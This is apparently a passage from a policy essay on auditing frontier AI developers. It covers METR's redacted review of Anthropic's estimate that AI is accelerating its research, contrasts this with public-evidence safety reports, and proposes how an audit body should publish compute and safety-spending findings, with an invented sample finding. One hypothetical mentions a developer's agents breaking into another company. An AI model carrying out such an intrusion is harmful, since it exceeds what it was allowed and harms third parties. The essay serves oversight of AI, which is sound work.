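Most, but not all, of the METR staff on the project supported the estimate of "about twice", according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening. METR said the estimate could be too high because the index favours tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates had risen again recently, or because the index has sometimes lagged behind models' real-world effects. METR saw no sign of a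 serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment and it was not confident in this conclusion.

The second report reviewed what Anthropic had published in August about the risk of automated research. Anthropic's safety framework sets an early-warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

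Anthropic stated in its public report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version. The central estimate in the private version was just under two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

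The sentence Anthropic published agreed with its central estimate but didn't tell readers how close that estimate was to the threshold. To its credit, Anthropic let METR publish these details in its review, though it had the right to redact them. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that Anthropic later stated in a filing for its share sale that it had crossed the threshold and was evaluating the implications.

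### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic left the main conclusions unchanged but removed much of the support for them. Readers therefore know what METR believes about each question but can check only some of its reasons.

| Question | What readers can see | What Anthropic removed | What readers can't judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is progress faster? | The index, its margin of error and the alternative analyses | More detailed estimates of the acceleration | Whether METR's other evidence is stronger than the index |
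| How much is due to AI? | Poll results, quotations from staff and the timing of the change | Most of the reasoning behind the 80% | Whether 80% is more plausible than, say, 40% |
| Will something slow it down? | METR's statement that it saw no serious bottleneck | The analysis of each possible bottleneck | Which limits are closest, and how close |
| What did METR examine? | A summary of the data | The detailed description | Whether an important kind of record was missing |

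METR told readers all this at the start of the report. It added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden. Much of the missing evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal, and that the report did not make its evidence transparent.

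In the argument that followed, the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, and that such runs tend to bring a single jump in ability. Allowing for the jump, he read the index as showing progress only 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the index was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the evidence that Anthropic had not redacted. 80,000 Hours reports both points, and both may be right. But Ord can't test the evidence that Shlegeris considers more important, so they can't do much more to settle the disagreement.

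Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that helping other developers speed up would worsen the risks METR was worried about. In the post, which ETV Bharat reproduced, he called this a trade-off the company was still assessing. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report with Anthropic's analysis.

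Brinsa complained that the public was given the conclusions without the evidence. thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all. He also backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

McCandlish's safety argument is a good reason to keep research methods from rivals, but a poor one for keeping them from a government that has to decide whether to slow the industry down. Until someone else can examine the missing evidence, the claim of "about twice as fast" is best treated as the informed opinion of people who saw the data. It has some outside support. 80,000 Hours reports that Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, analysed public data expecting to cast doubt on the result but ended up convinced.

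### Redaction in METR's other reports

A company's formal rights over publication are a poor guide to how much it will withhold from readers. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. But the reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report, so they had less confidential information to reveal than METR's team had in November. Redaction is likely to matter most in audits that give reviewers the most access to confidential information.

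For its report on four companies in the spring of 2026, METR wrote each company a private report. The companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could publish but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers can learn from one sentence like this whether the redactions matter, and an auditor can include it without harming the company.

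In May 2026, METR also publicly criticized Anthropic's February report on automated research, writing that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, METR found that a staff survey in the report was weak evidence because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. The second version of the review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, has an appendix explaining how it differs from the first. An audit body could include a similar appendix whenever a company corrects its figures after seeing a draft.

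### Reports written from public evidence

Other reports need no redaction because their writers have no inside access. The best known are the International AI Safety Report, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index and the reports of the UN's scientific panel on AI.

| | International AI Safety Report | AI Safety Index | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | More than 100 independent experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio | The institute's staff gather evidence, and outside experts give the grades | 40 scientists, appointed by the General Assembly and serving in a personal capacity |
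| Who can change the text | The writers; governments' nominees comment on drafts | The institute and its graders; companies can supply information | The panel |
| How often | Yearly, with shorter updates; the 2026 edition came out in February | About twice a year, most recently in summer 2026 | Yearly |
| Compute | Trends drawn from published estimates | No audited totals | Can assess existing research, but not demand records |
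| Safety spending | No audited figures for companies | Grades for published safety research and similar evidence, not audited budgets | No power to obtain budgets |

No developer can remove a sentence from any of these reports, and all three can cover companies that would refuse an auditor. The UN panel is also more independent of governments than its origin might suggest. Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line, but the resolution that created the AI panel gives them no such role.

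These reports are limited to what someone has already made public. Anthropic did not publish its 6% safety share until September 2026, so the International AI Safety Report's February edition and the summer edition of the index could not have used it. Their next editions can quote the figure, but only as Anthropic's own claim. An audit body could therefore complement these reports by supplying a few verified numbers each quarter, and larger panels could explain what those numbers mean for the world.

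### When to publish

METR's reports have no regular timetable. It lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, spaced 16 to 165 days apart. The irregularity is understandable for a non-profit that depends on when companies publish their own reports and agree to give it access. But when nothing appears for five months, outsiders can't tell whether the auditor had nothing to report, had too few staff or was arguing with the company.

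A body with legal powers should publish on fixed dates. Under the model clause, developers file their returns within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The body could publish its findings 30 days after that, labelling each figure as reported, checked by sample or fully audited. If it missed the date, it would publish the reason and name any developer that had caused the delay.

The body could issue a short report on a single event that can't wait for the next quarterly report, such as a developer's agents breaking into another company or an auditor discovering an undeclared cluster. It should still publish its regular reports. If it published only after incidents, it would have no findings from ordinary quarters for comparison, and companies would come to regard every report as an accusation.

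Publication also affects share prices, now that at least one frontier developer is publicly traded. The body should release each report to everyone at once, outside trading hours, and limit how many people at the company see the draft.

### Which figures to publish

The body should publish the share of research compute that each company puts into safety, and use industry totals only for details that would reveal a company's methods or plans. Totals protect each company's secrets, but they can hide large changes. Suppose company A uses 40 of the industry's 100 units of research compute, company B uses 30, and both put 6% into safety research. If A then halves its share to 3% while B raises its share to 10%, their combined safety research stays at 4.2 units and the industry total doesn't change. A total also gives a company no reason to improve, since nobody can see who is responsible for it.

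A report might print a range instead of an exact value because the value is uncertain or because it must be kept secret, and readers need to know which reason applies. If an auditor's sample suggests a safety share between 5% and 7%, printing only "6%" would overstate the auditor's certainty. To keep a company's exact research compute secret, the report might give a band such as "300 million to 500 million chip-hours". Wide bands are risky for safety shares, because a company listed at "5% to 10%" could cut its share by a third, from 9% to 6%, without changing the published range.

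Bands are most harmful near a threshold. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" was in effect a band with an upper limit of 2, and the private indicator stood at 1.97. Where a company has made a promise or a law sets a limit, the report should give the best estimate, its range and one of three answers: kept, not kept, or impossible to tell. If a company promised 6% and the range was 5% to 7%, the answer would be "impossible to tell".

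Exact compute totals are the hardest findings to publish, because a rival could use them to infer how large a company's next model may be. The body could publish a range at first and the exact total a year later. By then the total would be of little use to competitors, but readers could still use it to check whether the range was accurate.

### A confidential annex

Much of what Anthropic removed from METR's report could have gone to a government in a confidential annex. This would let someone other than METR and Anthropic examine the evidence, and would address McCandlish's worry about helping rivals. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, gives the government the unredacted reports of licensed assessors and the evidence behind them.

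A confidential annex is useful only if its readers understand it and can act on it. The body should send it to a named office with technical staff and to a small group of legislators from more than one party, so that ministers can't suppress an awkward finding on their own. It could publish a hash of the annex so that a later inquiry could confirm that nobody had altered the text. The law should also set a deadline for making the annex public, perhaps three years unless a court agrees to keep part of it secret.

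A collection of developers' secrets would be worth stealing. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen an access key for public models and had later probed its public systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. The annex should contain only the evidence a reader needs to check the findings, and the raw logs should stay with the company.

Companies may try to put everything in the annex. To limit this, the audit body rather than the company should decide each redaction, with a quick appeal to a court. A sensible rule would let companies protect methods, designs and future plans, but never the result of the audit or a failure to keep a promise. The public report should state how many redactions the company requested, how many the body accepted and whether any finding depends on the redacted material.

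### The company's reply, and the limits of the audit

A company that disagrees with a finding should be able to reply where readers will see it. McCandlish replied to METR on social media, so many people who read the report would have missed his answer. The audit body could print the company's reply, unedited and up to 300 words long, on the same page as the finding. The company should give any evidence that a number is wrong in its comments on the draft, and use the reply for objections to the conclusion.

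The auditor should also state in the report what it could not check, giving the amount involved, the reason and the effect on the result. "We relied on information provided by management" is too general to be useful. The auditor might instead write: "A supplier refused to confirm 6 million chip-hours. If all of them went to capability research, the safety share would be 5.4% instead of 5.5%." Readers can then see that the gap hardly affects the safety share, though it might matter a great deal to someone checking for an undeclared training run.

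### How reports mislead

The most common problem with published findings is that they come out late. METR's May review of Anthropic's February report covered models up to Opus 4.6, and METR warned readers that it did not apply to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. Its November review covered models as of 15 July, 113 days earlier, and Anthropic had since finished training at least two newer ones. Some delay is unavoidable because auditors have to read evidence and negotiate redactions. The audit body can shorten the delay for compute figures by publishing the checked totals first and classifying safety research, which takes longer, in a later report.

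Vague wording can make even a prompt report useless. If an auditor writes that a company "devotes significant resources to safety," the claim is too vague for anyone to dispute. Companies may prefer such phrases, and auditors who want to avoid an argument may use them. Auditors can test a sentence by asking whether a reader could name a figure that would make it false.

The AI Safety Index and similar rankings have a different problem, because their grades rest on disclosure. Suppose one developer puts 8% of its research compute into safety research and publishes nothing, while another puts in 3% and publishes a detailed account. The second would probably get the better grade. That may be fair as a grade for openness, and it encourages companies to publish, but readers are likely to take it as a grade for safety. An audit body should avoid combining its results into a single letter grade,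 and should mark missing evidence as missing instead of scoring it as zero.

Readers can also mistake a clean result for proof of safety. Financial auditors have struggled with this for decades. KPMG signed a clean opinion on Silicon Valley Bank's accounts in February 2023, and the bank failed two weeks later. The opinion covered whether the accounts were fairly stated, not whether the bank was well run. Similarly, a developer could report its compute accurately, keep all its promises on safety spending and still release a dangerous model. Companies will be tempted to advertise an audit as an endorsement, so the contract or statute should forbid them to quote the result without the sentence that states its limits.

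### A sample finding

The example below covers July to September 2028 for an invented developer, Larkfield AI. The body publishes it on 29 November, 60 days after the quarter ends. Compute is in millions of H100-equivalent hours, and ranges in brackets show the auditor's uncertainty.

| Measure | Larkfield reported | The body found | Previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 1,000 | 1,006, of which 6 unverified | 880 |
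| Research compute | 400 | 400 | 340 |
| Safety research | 34 | 22 (20–24) | 21 |
| Narrow safety share: safety research ÷ research compute | 8.5% | 5.5% (5.0%–6.0%) | 6.2% |
| Broad safety share: all safety categories except security ÷ total compute | 10.2% | 8.9% | 9.0% |
| Safety researchers, out of all research staff | 150 of 1,500 | 150 of 1,500 | 140 of 1,400 |
| Money for safety research, out of all research spending | $106 million of $1,175 million | $82 million of $1,175 million | $77 million of $1,030 million |
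| Largest training run, in FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ (1.1–1.7 × 10²⁶) | 6 × 10²⁵ |

| Part of the finding | Text |
|---|---|
| Result | Larkfield promised to use at least 8% of its research compute for safety research in every quarter. It used about 5.5%. **It did not keep its promise.** |
| Why the figures differ | Larkfield counted about 12 million hours of work on making its products follow instructions. Under the body's published definition, this is mixed work. The estimate comes from 300 jobs labelled as safety research, which the auditors chose at random in proportion to the compute they used. |
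| Change since last quarter | Safety research grew by about 1 million hours. Research compute grew by 60 million, so the safety share fell. |
| What the auditors could not check | A foreign supplier refused to confirm 6 million hours. Even if all of them had gone to safety research, the share would have been about 7%. They could have supplied roughly 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of undeclared training. The auditors also cannot rule out a data centre missing from Larkfield's accounts. |
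| Redactions | Larkfield asked for three and the body accepted two, which cover the name of an unreleased model and the location of a data centre. No finding depends on them. The government has the full evidence in a confidential annex. |
| Larkfield's reply | "A model that misunderstands instructions can cause serious accidents. We consider this work safety research and will ask the body to change its definition." |
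| What this finding means | It covers the resources Larkfield used in one quarter. It does not show that Larkfield's models are safe or unsafe, or that 8% would be enough. |
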